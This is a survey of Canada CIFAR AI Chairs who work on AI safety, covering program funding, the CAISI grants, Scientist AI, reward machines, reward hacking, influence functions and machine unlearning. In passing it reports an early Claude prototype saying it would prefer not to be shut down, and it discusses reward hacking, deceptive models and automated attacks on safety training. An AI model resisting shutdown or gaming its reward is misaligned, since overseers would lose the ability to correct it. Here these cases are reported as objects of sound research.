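# Canada CIFAR AI Chairs working on AI safety, robustness and interpretability

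## What the chairs are, and which holders work on safety

A Canada CIFAR AI Chair is a renewable five-year research award for AI researchers at Canadian universities. The federal government pays for the chairs, and CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research) runs the program. Every holder belongs to one of three national AI institutes, which are Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto, and Amii (the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute) in Edmonton. The institute need not be in the holder's city. Jeff Clune, for example, teaches at the University of British Columbia and belongs to Vector. Holders work on many subjects, including drug discovery, robotics and AI safety.

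### The program and its money

The government created the chairs in 2017 to attract researchers from abroad and keep those already in Canada. The federal industry department, ISED, puts the first phase of the national AI strategy, from 2017 to 2022, at 125 million Canadian dollars in its *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. That sum covered the three institutes as well as the chairs. An institute nominates each candidate, and CIFAR announces new and renewed chairs in batches, often several a year. Each appointment or renewal brings five years of funding.

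By far the largest recent batch came on May 21, 2026. *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) lists 42 chairs at nine universities, 22 of them new and 20 renewed, and gives the program's total as 143. Amii received 32 of the 42. The announcement doesn't give individual amounts, but *David Kristjanson Duvenaud*, the CV of a Toronto holder who works on alignment, lists a chair worth CAD 750,000 in 2021 and a renewal for the same amount in 2026, or $150,000 a year. The $24 million averages about $571,000 per holder, so awards probably vary in size.

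The money pays for people and time. In *New and returning AI talent at CIFAR* (Brooks, 2025), Nicolas Papernot, a Toronto specialist in the security of machine learning, says the program paid for a faculty membership at Vector and made possible the group's work on security threats and on machine unlearning (removing the effect of chosen training data from a trained model). In *Advancing AI research in Canada* (Brooks, 2025), the roboticist Liam Paull describes the funds as unrestricted, and David Rolnick mentions students in "high-risk harder-to-fund areas". These are remarks by grateful recipients on the funder's own website. Still, unrestricted money lets a professor take up a subject such as extinction risk without first persuading a grant panel that it is a legitimate research subject.

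According to Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors*, the May round's $24 million was the last of the $162.2 million that CIFAR administers for the chairs, and the newest terms end with the funding cycle in 2031. CIFAR and the institutes had asked in July 2025 for another $186 million to carry the program to 2036. The federal government responded on June 4, 2026, with a new national strategy, *AI for All*. University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* puts the planned number of chairs at nearly 200, as does CIFAR's *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026). McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reported funding for roughly 70 more appointments. Adding 70 to 143 would give 213, so presumably some of the new appointees will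 replace holders who leave.

CIFAR had named six more holders by mid-October 2026 (HEC Montréal, *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance*, 2026), so the May figure of 143 is slightly out of date.

### Which holders work on safety

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly on unusual or deliberately misleading inputs. Interpretability means explaining why a model produced an output by examining its internal workings or its training data.

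Definitions of alignment vary. CIFAR's French-language biography of Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, describes it as getting AI systems to do what human communities want. The reference to communities matters because a system could do what its owner wants and still harm everybody else.

CIFAR has no category for safety, so the selection of holders in the table is editorial. It covers people whose research or public statements bear on how AI systems go wrong or how much danger they pose. "Listed 2026" means that the holder appears in CIFAR's July 2026 list, which doesn't give years of appointment. The earliest firm date for Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila, is November 2024, when Brooks (2024) already described him as a holder in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*.

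| Institute | Holder | University | Appointment or renewal | Safety-relevant subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mila | Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal | holder by 2024 | Scientist AI, a proposed system that predicts honestly and has no goals of its own |
| Mila | David Krueger | Université de Montréal | new 2025 | Alignment failures, robustness, extinction risk |
| Mila | Siva Reddy | McGill | listed 2026 | Safety of language models and AI agents |
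| Mila | Golnoosh Farnadi | McGill | renewed 2025 | Fairness and responsible AI |
| Mila | Irina Rish | Université de Montréal | listed 2026 | Robustness and scaling of large models |
| Mila | Foutse Khomh | Polytechnique Montréal | renewed 2026 | Safety testing for robotics, coding and driving |
| Mila | Blake Richards | McGill | listed 2026 | Neuroscience and AI; public statements on risk |
| Mila | Catherine Régis | Université de Montréal | new 2023 | Law and policy |
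| Vector | Nicolas Papernot | Toronto | renewed 2025 | Security, privacy, machine unlearning |
| Vector | Roger Grosse | Toronto | new 2017, renewed 2023 | Tracing outputs to training data; catastrophic risk |
| Vector | David Duvenaud | Toronto | new 2021, renewed 2026 | Alignment tests; gradual loss of human control |
| Vector | Jeff Clune | British Columbia | new 2022, renewed 2026 | Self-improving AI and its dangers |
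| Vector | Sheila McIlraith | Toronto | renewed 2025 | Formal rules for the behaviour of AI agents |
| Vector | Zhijing Jin | Toronto | new 2025 | Safety of groups of AI agents |
| Amii | Richard Sutton | Alberta | renewed 2026 | Reinforcement learning; public statements on risk |

Several of these dates each come from a single announcement. The date of Clune's first appointment is from Sandusky (2022), *CIFAR, Amii and the Vector Institute name eight new Canada CIFAR AI*; the date of Farnadi's renewal is from Brooks (2025), *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*; and the date of Régis's appointment is from the 2023 notice *Canada’s AI leadership strengthened through new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*. Grosse's two dates are from CIFAR's *Roger Grosse*.

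A looser criterion would include more people, especially at Amii, where Bei Jiang and Linglong Kong both hold grants for alignment research. At Mila it would add Gauthier Gidel, who looks for ways to break the safety training of language models, and AJung Moon, one of the six new chairs in autumn 2026. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* describes Moon's subject as methods for evaluating the safety of a whole robot before deployment.

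Two appointees from May 2026 are harder to classify. Hemmadi calls Blair Attard-Frost, at the University of Alberta, a prominent voice in debates on Canadian AI policy, a field that overlaps with safety but is much broader. Tim Rudner, a Vector nominee at the University of Toronto, has written introductory papers on AI safety for policymakers and fits the safety category better. The table omits both because CIFAR's announcement gives no research subject for either chair.

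### Two doubtful cases: Krueger and Hadfield

Krueger holds a chair. Brooks's announcement of October 2, 2025 lists "David Scott Krueger, Université de Montréal (new)" among Mila's holders, CIFAR's *David Krueger* dates the appointment to 2025, and the July 2026 list includes him. Copies of Mila's directory differ. A December 2025 copy of his entry, *David Scott Krueger*, lists a core academic membership and an assistant professorship but no chair. Because that staff page was two months behind, it is weak evidence against the funder's announcement.

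It is less clear whether Hadfield still holds a chair. Sandusky lists Hadfield, at Vector and the University of Toronto, among eight new holders in October 2022, and a five-year term from that date would run until 2027. In June 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) still used the title for Hadfield, but gave the affiliation as Johns Hopkins University in the United States, on leave from Toronto. By November 2026, neither Vector Institute's *Gillian K. Hadfield* nor Hadfield's *Bio* mentioned a chair. Hadfield's remaining post at Toronto is a "status-only" professorship of law.

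CIFAR's July 2026 list also omits Hadfield, but this is weak evidence because the same copy omits Hugo Larochelle and Russell Dinnage, who received chairs or renewals two months earlier. The two biographies are better evidence, but they are imperfect because both include former posts and neither mentions the chair even among those. Hadfield most likely held a chair from 2022 until at least June 2025 and gave it up when the leave from Toronto became permanent.

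### The CAISI Research Program

The chairs fund researchers, whatever they choose to study. Canada's dedicated funding for safety research comes through the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which the federal government launched in November 2024 after committing $50 million that April. Brooks reported at the launch that the National Research Council runs one branch of the work, on government priorities such as cybersecurity. CIFAR received $27 million to run the other, the CAISI Research Program at CIFAR, for independent academic research. Two chair holders, Papernot and Régis, have co-directed the program since CIFAR appointed them on December 12, 2024.

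Its mandate covers both short-term and long-term risks. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the co-directors told a webinar the program would at first concentrate on known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, privacy and bias, rather than on the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. CAISI has no regulatory power. Régis conceded that the gap between the program's budget and the billions that companies spend on AI was "certainly a challenge", with no easy solution.

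The first grants, in June 2025, funded ten Catalyst projects at $100,000 each for one year, enough to support one or two postdoctoral researchers. Each project had at least one chair holder, counting Hadfield. Bengio's project was to train a model to infer the hidden reasons behind statements, as a step toward a guardrail that monitors AI agents. McIlraith's was to turn documents such as a training manual into formal rules that people can read and that an agent's behaviour must satisfy. Gidel proposed an automatic attack on language models, adapting methods first used to fool image classifiers, so that developers could find weaknesses sooner. Khomh and Lei Ma worked on testing models that handle several kinds of input, and Hadfield worked on a debate method for improving AI agents' reasoning about social norms.

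Other Catalyst projects are further from what most people in the field would call alignment. Matthew Taylor's project is a tool for detecting foreign interference, and Alán Aspuru-Guzik's is a version of an aircraft's black box for automated chemistry laboratories.

In *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, Davidson (2026) put the first year's awards at $2.4 million across 12 projects, about nine percent of the $27 million. The description of the program's aims at that point still included long-term risks, such as the loss of human control over increasingly autonomous systems.

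They are easier to see in the next round. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) had announced a partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, on alignment research. Four Canadian grants followed in February 2026, each worth $165,000 for one year with a possible second, and Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, gives the projects:

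- Jin will use game theory to look for provable guarantees about groups of AI agents that act together without supervision.
- Kong asks whether corrective training is a trustworthy remedy for a model that has learned to game its reward or to deceive, or whether such a model needs more basic safeguards.
- Jiang will estimate failure rates so low that ordinary testing would never catch a single failure, with statistical tools for rare events.
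- Yonatan Kahn, a Toronto professor and the only one of the four without a chair, will generate artificial physics data whose true structure is known, to test what models actually learn.

That brought the program to sixteen projects. The June 2026 strategy then included a promise of another $50 million for CAISI, according to McLauchlan. Canada's safety researchers are a small group. Chair holders run the program and receive most of its grants, and its first research priorities came from an international report that Bengio led.

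### Other posts

Many holders have a second employer or a company of their own, and some of these posts are relevant to interpreting their work and their statements about risk. CIFAR lists Grosse's institutions as Toronto, Vector and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Duvenaud has left Anthropic, where he led a team of five from June 2023 to October 2024. The team built tests of whether a model could undermine its own evaluation. Clune recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that is trying to build self-improving AI. Hemmadi reports that it was valued at US$4 billion in its first funding round. Hadfield works part-time at Google and advised OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. Before coming to Montréal, Krueger worked at the University of Cambridge and was a research director at the UK AI Security Institute.

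Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is developing Scientist AI. Duvenaud also appears on its team pages, but LawZero's *David Duvenaud* gives only a biography and two affiliations, the University of Toronto and the chair, and lists no role at LawZero. Duvenaud's CV, current to 2026, lists no job there either. Both documents are consistent with an advisory tie, but neither supports calling Duvenaud a member of LawZero's staff.

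## Theoretical work: safety proofs, reward specification and social norms

Developers usually train an AI system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system to raise the score. The score may leave out something people care about, and a capable system may raise it in ways nobody intended. Several chair holders do theoretical work on this problem. Bengio's approach is the most radical because the core of the system gets no score for real-world results.

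### Scientist AI

Bengio worries that training could give a language model goals that no designer specified. The model first learns to imitate text by people, who write with purposes of their own, and developers then reward it for answers that evaluators like. Either stage could produce such goals, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call implicit agency in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no stake in what people do with the estimates.

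The design starts with software that would rewrite each source in the training text so that its form shows what kind of evidence it is. Direct measurements, proven theorems and program outputs count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview, gives the example that Ptolemy did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though the claim is false. Training on many flat-Earth posts would then teach the model about the people who post them, without pushing it to conclude that the Earth is flat.

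For each record of someone claiming x, the model must also assign a probability to x itself, as one possible explanation for the claim. This trains it on factual statements in subjects such as psychology, where verified facts are scarce. Users could later ask questions in the factual form and get an estimate of the truth, whereas an ordinary language model produces what a person would probably say. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the rewriting step but give no finished algorithm, which is a large gap because everything later in the design depends on that step.

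The Predictor produces the probabilities. Given a context x and a statement y, it outputs Q(y | x), an approximation to the Bayesian posterior probability of y. The posterior starts from a prior that favours shorter explanations of the world and reweights each explanation by how well it accounts for the data. The training loss is zero only if Q matches the posterior on every question. A companion model, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might bear on a question, like the steps of a proof sketch, and the Predictor scores each of them.

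Training takes no account of what happens after the Predictor gives an answer. Developers may not reward a version of the Predictor, or choose one saved copy over another, because its answers led to good results or because its later forecasts came true. The ban on rewarding later accuracy addresses an old worry that a question-answering AI would have a reason to make the world easier to predict. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the extreme case of a system that makes the world simpler by getting people to kill each other.

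The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats each answer as an outside intervention ("suppose this answer went out"), and no training signal flows back from the forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these hypotheticals accurately is an open problem. Sometimes more than one answer would come true if given, as when voters trust an election forecast enough to follow it. In those cases, separate code chooses among the answers using explicit criteria that people can audit.

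That code also contains the guardrail. People name a harmful event H in plain language. For each candidate answer, the code gets the Predictor's probability of H if the answer is released and if it isn't. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a set threshold. In an invented example, H has a 1% chance if the system stays silent and a 2% chance if it answers. The odds roughly double, from 1:99 to 1:49, so the code would block the answer if the threshold were equivalent to a 50% rise in the odds. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the same check could block harmful actions by other AI systems.

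### The safety bound

A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would have no aims of its own, but no real training run gets that far. The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, concerns the imperfect Predictors along the way. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, over the whole deployment, by more than a limit that the designers fix in advance. At any training step,

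probability of having a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If the randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into narrow bands by their loss before training, R_shell is the highest proportion of dangerous Predictors within any band. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the proportion in any band.

As a hypothetical example, if R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of having a dangerous Predictor is at most 0.1%. With the same R_shell and a C_bad of a million, the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

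The proof takes a few lines. In every band, the dangerous share at step t is at most C_bad times the starting share, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The average over the bands therefore can't exceed C_bad × R_shell either. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" given the limit on C_bad. The hard part is showing that C_bad × R_shell is small, and their argument for that is mostly informal.

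For R_shell, they argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. One of their examples is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where serious harm to 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgments per user. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^-20,000. They add that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The caveat about independence matters because a network that had learned one wrong rule, say that flattery is harmless, could make most of those errors together. They also concede in an appendix that the rarity can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes.

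The argument for C_bad is that nothing in training points toward dangerous Predictors, so training could concentrate on them only by accident. This is plausible, but such an accident needn't be rare. Dangerous Predictors might share some ordinary feature that training favours, such as a simple but mistaken model of what hurts people.

Nobody can compute either number directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one narrow band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find them wouldn't confirm it. Random sampling is also unlikely to help at the low losses that matter most, since practically no randomly initialised network has a loss as low as a trained one's.

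A weaker result does not require the limit on C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as one with a guardrail that uses the posterior itself. This result assumes that such a guardrail would be good enough. Both results define "dangerous" according to the posterior, so they don't account for a hazard if the data contain too little information about it.

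The bound covers hidden aims inside a single Predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, errors from too little data or computing power, or the safety of agents that developers build on top of it. LawZero describes similar limits in its announcement, saying that the formal case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

### Objections, cost and timing

Some doubts about feasibility predate the theorem. One commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that set out an earlier version of the design, doubted that a system generating hypotheses about the world has no persistent goals. The commenter argued that a powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its picture of the world could act like goals. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues more broadly that the method would fall short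 for both practical and theoretical reasons. The 2026 paper contains a partial answer to the commenter. Whatever their source, the errors would have to line up across many safety questions to cause the kind of harm the theorem covers, and Bengio and colleagues expect that to be rare.

Asked after a talk which part of the scheme might prove hardest, Bengio (2025) answered in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the meaning of the factual statements might drift inside the model, so that "x is true" came to stand for something else. Bengio had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out, and suggested tests that compare the meanings with those in a normal language model. Another questioner said that an adversary who knew the scheme could plant false data. Bengio replied that doubtful text would enter only as somebody's claim. That helps against planted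 falsehoods, but not against an attack on the rewriting software itself.

Rob Wiblin, interviewing Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a monitor as capable as the system it watches would double a company's computing bill, because the company would have to train two models. Bengio called this roughly right but expects a guardrail to need less computing power, since it specialises in predicting harm. A full Scientist AI agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which is more than LawZero can afford. Fine-tuning an existing model is far cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to a model trained from scratch.

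Wiblin also asked why companies weren't already investing if, as Bengio believes, the method could make models more capable as well as safer. Bengio said that competition leaves them little attention for a different approach. He also acknowledged that the mathematics, which is now public, wasn't public at the time.

The objection about timing is harder to dismiss. Wiblin explained why some researchers prefer to patch current systems. If crude fixes cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, they reduce the risk four times as much as a perfect method that removes the last 10%. Bengio answered that the world should do both, and that a rough guardrail without the full guarantee could be ready early and give researchers more time. The two approaches do compete for researchers, but the argument for patching depends on patches continuing to work on much more capable systems, and Bengio doubts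 that they will.

Experiments could settle some of this. LawZero plans to train small models (fewer than about 10 billion weights) from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune larger models and measure whether deception falls. In early work, most of the openly available models that LawZero tried lost benchmark performance after a little fine-tuning, whatever the data, probably because their developers had fitted them to the benchmarks. This makes it hard to tell whether the new method reduces capability.

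LawZero doesn't seem to have published results from a working Scientist AI. Its research page listed none in late November 2026, but this is weak evidence because the page also omitted the safety paper. *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article Be Giant published that month, gives 2027 as the planned date for demonstrating the first working products.

### Reward machines

Bengio once showed a group of reinforcement learning researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil". In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. AI companies rely heavily on the method and show no sign of abandoning it, so it matters how people specify the rewards.

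A learning system normally receives only a numerical reward, not the rule a programmer wrote to calculate it. In *Reward Machines* (2020), Toro Icarte, Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Sheila McIlraith proposed giving the system that rule as a small diagram of states and transitions.

Take an office robot that must fetch coffee and then deliver it. The programmer picks out two events that the robot can detect, reaching the coffee machine and reaching the office. The reward machine then has three states:

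| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Reaches the office | No coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office | Done | 1 |

Reaching the office earns 0 or 1 depending on what happened earlier. A reward based only on the robot's present location couldn't express this. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) sets out the formal definition compactly. A labelling function maps each step in the environment to the set of events that occurred. A transition function uses those events to determine the machine's next state, and each state has its own reward function.

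The robot can learn faster because it has the diagram. Suppose it enters the office without coffee and earns nothing. It can work out from the diagram that the same step would have earned a reward of 1 if it had been carrying coffee, so it starts to learn the delivery before it has ever found the coffee machine. It can also learn fetching and delivering as separate tasks, or receive small automatic rewards for progress from one state to the next. In Toro Icarte and Klassen's experiments on simple grid-like problems and continuous ones, these methods reduced the experience needed and improved the final behaviour.

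The diagram is attractive for safety because people can read it too. An inspector can check that the agent cannot earn the reward without the coffee, which is much harder to check in an arbitrary piece of reward code. McIlraith's CAISI project on turning manuals into formal rules for agents has a similar appeal.

A reward that is easy to read can still be the wrong one, however. A reward machine can express sequences, loops and conditions, but because it has finitely many states, it can't count without limit. For example, it couldn't require the robot to deliver exactly as many cups as it had collected if there were no cap on that number. It also depends on detecting events correctly. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses the case where the detectors make mistakes.

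### When a better score means a worse result

Reward hacking occurs when a system finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from cases in which the system exploits a bug in its environment, and notes that the boundary is fuzzy. Krueger's best-known theoretical contribution here is a co-written paper on flawed rewards, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. In this definition, the reward that the system trains on is a proxy for the true reward, which represents what people want. The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward.

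A proxy that leaves out part of the true reward can still be hacked. Suppose the office robot should deliver both coffee and letters, each worth one point, but the proxy counts only coffee. On an ordinary day, the robot delivers 6 coffees and 10 letters, which earns 6 points on the proxy and 16 on the true reward. If it instead delivers 8 coffees but only 4 letters, the proxy score rises to 8 while the true reward falls to 12.

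The theorem shows that this is nearly unavoidable. If the robot may follow any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or, trivially, if the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

The result is so restrictive because a policy's expected total reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The total is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. One can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each reward function as an arrow pointing toward higher totals. Because policies can mix actions in any proportion, the points fill a solid region, and a small step in any direction from a point inside it leads to another possible policy. If the arrows for the proxy and true rewards point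 in different directions, some step raises the proxy total and lowers the true one. This is impossible only if the arrows point the same way or one of them has zero length, which means that its reward is constant.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that using rewards for narrow tasks is in tension with aligning AI with human values, since a narrow task leaves out most of those values. The theorem doesn't show that training will find the harmful step, or that the loss would be large. If a robot could choose among only a few fixed policies, an imperfect proxy might well rank them correctly. Even with a correct reward, a system can learn the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

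### Who decides which norms apply

Scientist AI doesn't fully avoid the specification problem, because someone still has to define H. Bengio and colleagues leave this to people and admit that a definition that withstands optimisation would arguably solve alignment by itself. In the 2025 talk, Bengio said that deciding what is right and wrong is a social choice, to be made in a democracy if possible. Gillian Hadfield, who held a chair until at least June 2025, studies how societies make such choices.

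In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell compare a reward function to an employment contract. No contract covers every situation. An employer who asks a worker to carry boxes across a room needn't say to avoid the vase in the way, because custom and law fill in the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes can't rely on custom and law to do this.

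A longer list of rules wouldn't solve this, because no list anticipates everything, and communities disagree and change their minds. But communities have ways of settling which norms apply. In work with the political scientist Barry Weingast, Hadfield describes a legal order as an institution that classifies conduct as acceptable or not, together with many ordinary people who help punish what it condemns, partly because they expect others to join in. On this view, an aligned AI agent must be able to find out what the relevant institutions would decide, and those institutions must be able to decide cases about AI agents. Hadfield, Hadfield-Menell and Rakshit Trivedi have written a technical research agenda on both, which *Reading the Room* (2026) cites in its treatment of normative competence in language models.

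In a 2018 paper, Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Hadfield modelled what they call silly rules, such as some dress codes, which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Watching whether people enforce these rules is an easy way to learn whether the community enforces its rules in general. An AI system that ignored silly rules as noise would lose that information.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "normatively competent agents" along these lines. Such an agent would look for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain, such as queuing when nobody wants to wait, and treat it as evidence of a norm. When no norm is clear, it could simulate the agreement that the people affected would reach by bargaining, or consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

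A more rigid approach puts the rules outside the agent. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses a grammar from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. A shared strategy specifies who does what and under what conditions. A norm adds "must", "may" or "must not", and a rule also adds a penalty. "Delivery robots must not enter private offices after six" is a norm, and adding "or else the operator suspends them" makes it a rule. The proposal stores such rules as data that constrain agents while they run, on the view that training alone supplies only norms.

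This makes the rules easy to verify, but it gives up much of what Hadfield considers important, because the proposal relies only on explicit mechanisms and not on informal social pressure. A written rule about boxes also leaves open whether breaking a vase violates it, so some institution still has to decide. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), which offers seven design principles, raises another difficulty, which is that institutions can make a group of agents more capable without directing it toward anything people want.

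## Experiments on trained models: privacy, training data, agents and fairness

Several chair holders study trained models by experiment, because neither a theorem nor a set of rules shows what a particular model has learned. Roger Grosse looks for the training examples that produced a given behaviour, and Nicolas Papernot works on removing the effect of training examples that somebody wants deleted.

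### Tracing an output to its training data

When researchers asked an early prototype of Anthropic's Claude whether it consented to being shut down, it replied that it did not and would prefer to go on existing. The model might have been copying a science-fiction passage or have learned something more general about survival, and the reply alone isn't enough to tell which.

Grosse, who also works at Anthropic, studies such cases with influence functions, a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Retraining the model would answer the question directly, but it would take a full training run for each example. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a formula instead:

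influence of example z on output f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The calculation is easiest to follow from right to left:

1. L(z) is the model's loss, or error, on the training example. Its gradient, ∇L(z), gives the slope of that loss with respect to each of the model's weights. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights downhill.
2. H is the curvature matrix (the Hessian), which describes how sharply the total training loss bends in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse allows large moves in flat directions, where the rest of the data hardly object, and only small moves in steep ones.
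3. ∇f gives the change in the output for a small change in each weight. In the shutdown case, f is the log-probability of the reply.

For a hypothetical model with a single weight, where ∇f is 3, the curvature is 4 and ∇L(z) is −2, the influence is −3 × ¼ × −2 = 1.5. Adding one more copy of z to a training set of 1,000 examples would raise the output by about 1.5/1,000, or 0.0015.

With 52 billion weights, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Older methods avoid storing the matrix, but they can need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and, within each layer, treats the incoming signals as independent of the gradients at the output. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a curvature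 matrix of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million entries each. A final correction rescales the result along each of its main directions.

The search still took a lot of computation, because every candidate example needs its own gradient. In a talk that December, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) said that the team first tried filtering the candidates by word overlap. This discarded the most interesting examples, so they searched about 10 million unfiltered sequences, sharing the work across about 50 queries at a time.

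For a model with 810 million weights, the training sequences that most influenced the shutdown reply merely shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential sequence was a scene from a sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the computer HAL seems lonely, and the second was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. English sequences had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the exchange in the smallest model, but in the largest they influenced the translations as strongly as they influenced the English original.

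Grosse and colleagues concluded that such role-playing comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because the assistant that gave the reply had been fine-tuned (trained further on chosen examples), while the influence calculations used the model from before fine-tuning. The calculations therefore couldn't have detected a cause in fine-tuning, which Grosse considers the more likely source of serious trouble.

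Other researchers later independently tested the finding that training on "George Washington was the first president" had almost no influence on a model's ability to complete "The first president was". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts stated in one order and found that it did no better than chance when the order was reversed, a failure now known as the reversal curse.

The largest models at the time of the 2023 study already exceeded the 52 billion weights it covered. The study also checked its estimates against a mathematical stand-in for retraining rather than actual retraining. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) did compare predictions with actual retraining. Its method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to speed up the older step-by-step calculation, so that hundreds of steps are enough. The rank correlation between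 predicted and actual effects was around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several trained models. For one image network, it rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA. This is good enough to list training examples that are possible causes, but not to prove that the top-ranked example is the cause.

Part of the difficulty is that training is random. Two runs on identical data give different models, so a change after retraining may have nothing to do with the deleted example. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, including Grosse and David Krueger, therefore predict the whole spread of results over many runs. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the results vary far more between runs. A method that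 predicts only averages would miss this second effect. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the effect of following a weight change through a long training run. This helps explain why influence functions work on neural networks, which lack the single best set of weights that the classical derivation requires.

Faster methods may be good enough for some purposes. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replaced the single output f with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait, such as "evil". They ranked the fine-tuning data by influence on the trait, removed the worst examples and retrained the model. This method worked better than ordinary influence functions on four datasets that each mixed normal examples with harmful or faulty ones, but it was no faster. A much cruder method, which only measures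 how strongly each example activates the trait's direction, took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions.

On a real set of assistant conversations, the shortcut selected the safest 5% of the data. A model trained on that 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on everything (both scored 67% on the benchmark), and another language model gave it an "evil" score of 0.8 instead of about 2.3. The shortcut sometimes failed completely when the harmful data looked unlike the test questions, as with faulty arithmetic solutions that made a model more malicious in general. Developers most need help in these cases, so the more compute-intensive methods are still useful. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* studies a more realistic case, in which a harmful behaviour arose by itself during the preference training of the open OLMo 2 models.

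### Deleting data from a model

Privacy laws in Europe, Canada and California give people some right to have their data erased. Deleting a record from a database doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Retraining the model from scratch without the record would remove it, but this is very expensive.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Papernot's group, shows how organising training data in advance reduces the retraining needed to remove a record. Suppose a company divides 100,000 records into 20 shards of 5,000, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every prediction. If one person withdraws a record, the company retrains only the model that was trained on it, using the other 4,999 records in the shard, about a twentieth of the data. It can reduce retraining further by feeding in each shard as 50 slices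 of 100 records and saving a copy of the model before each new slice. If the record was in slice 30, retraining starts from the copy saved just before that slice.

The savings shrink as requests accumulate. Eight random deletions would fall in about seven of the 20 shards. With 20 shards of 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues measured:

| Task | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
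|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| House-number photographs (SVHN) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
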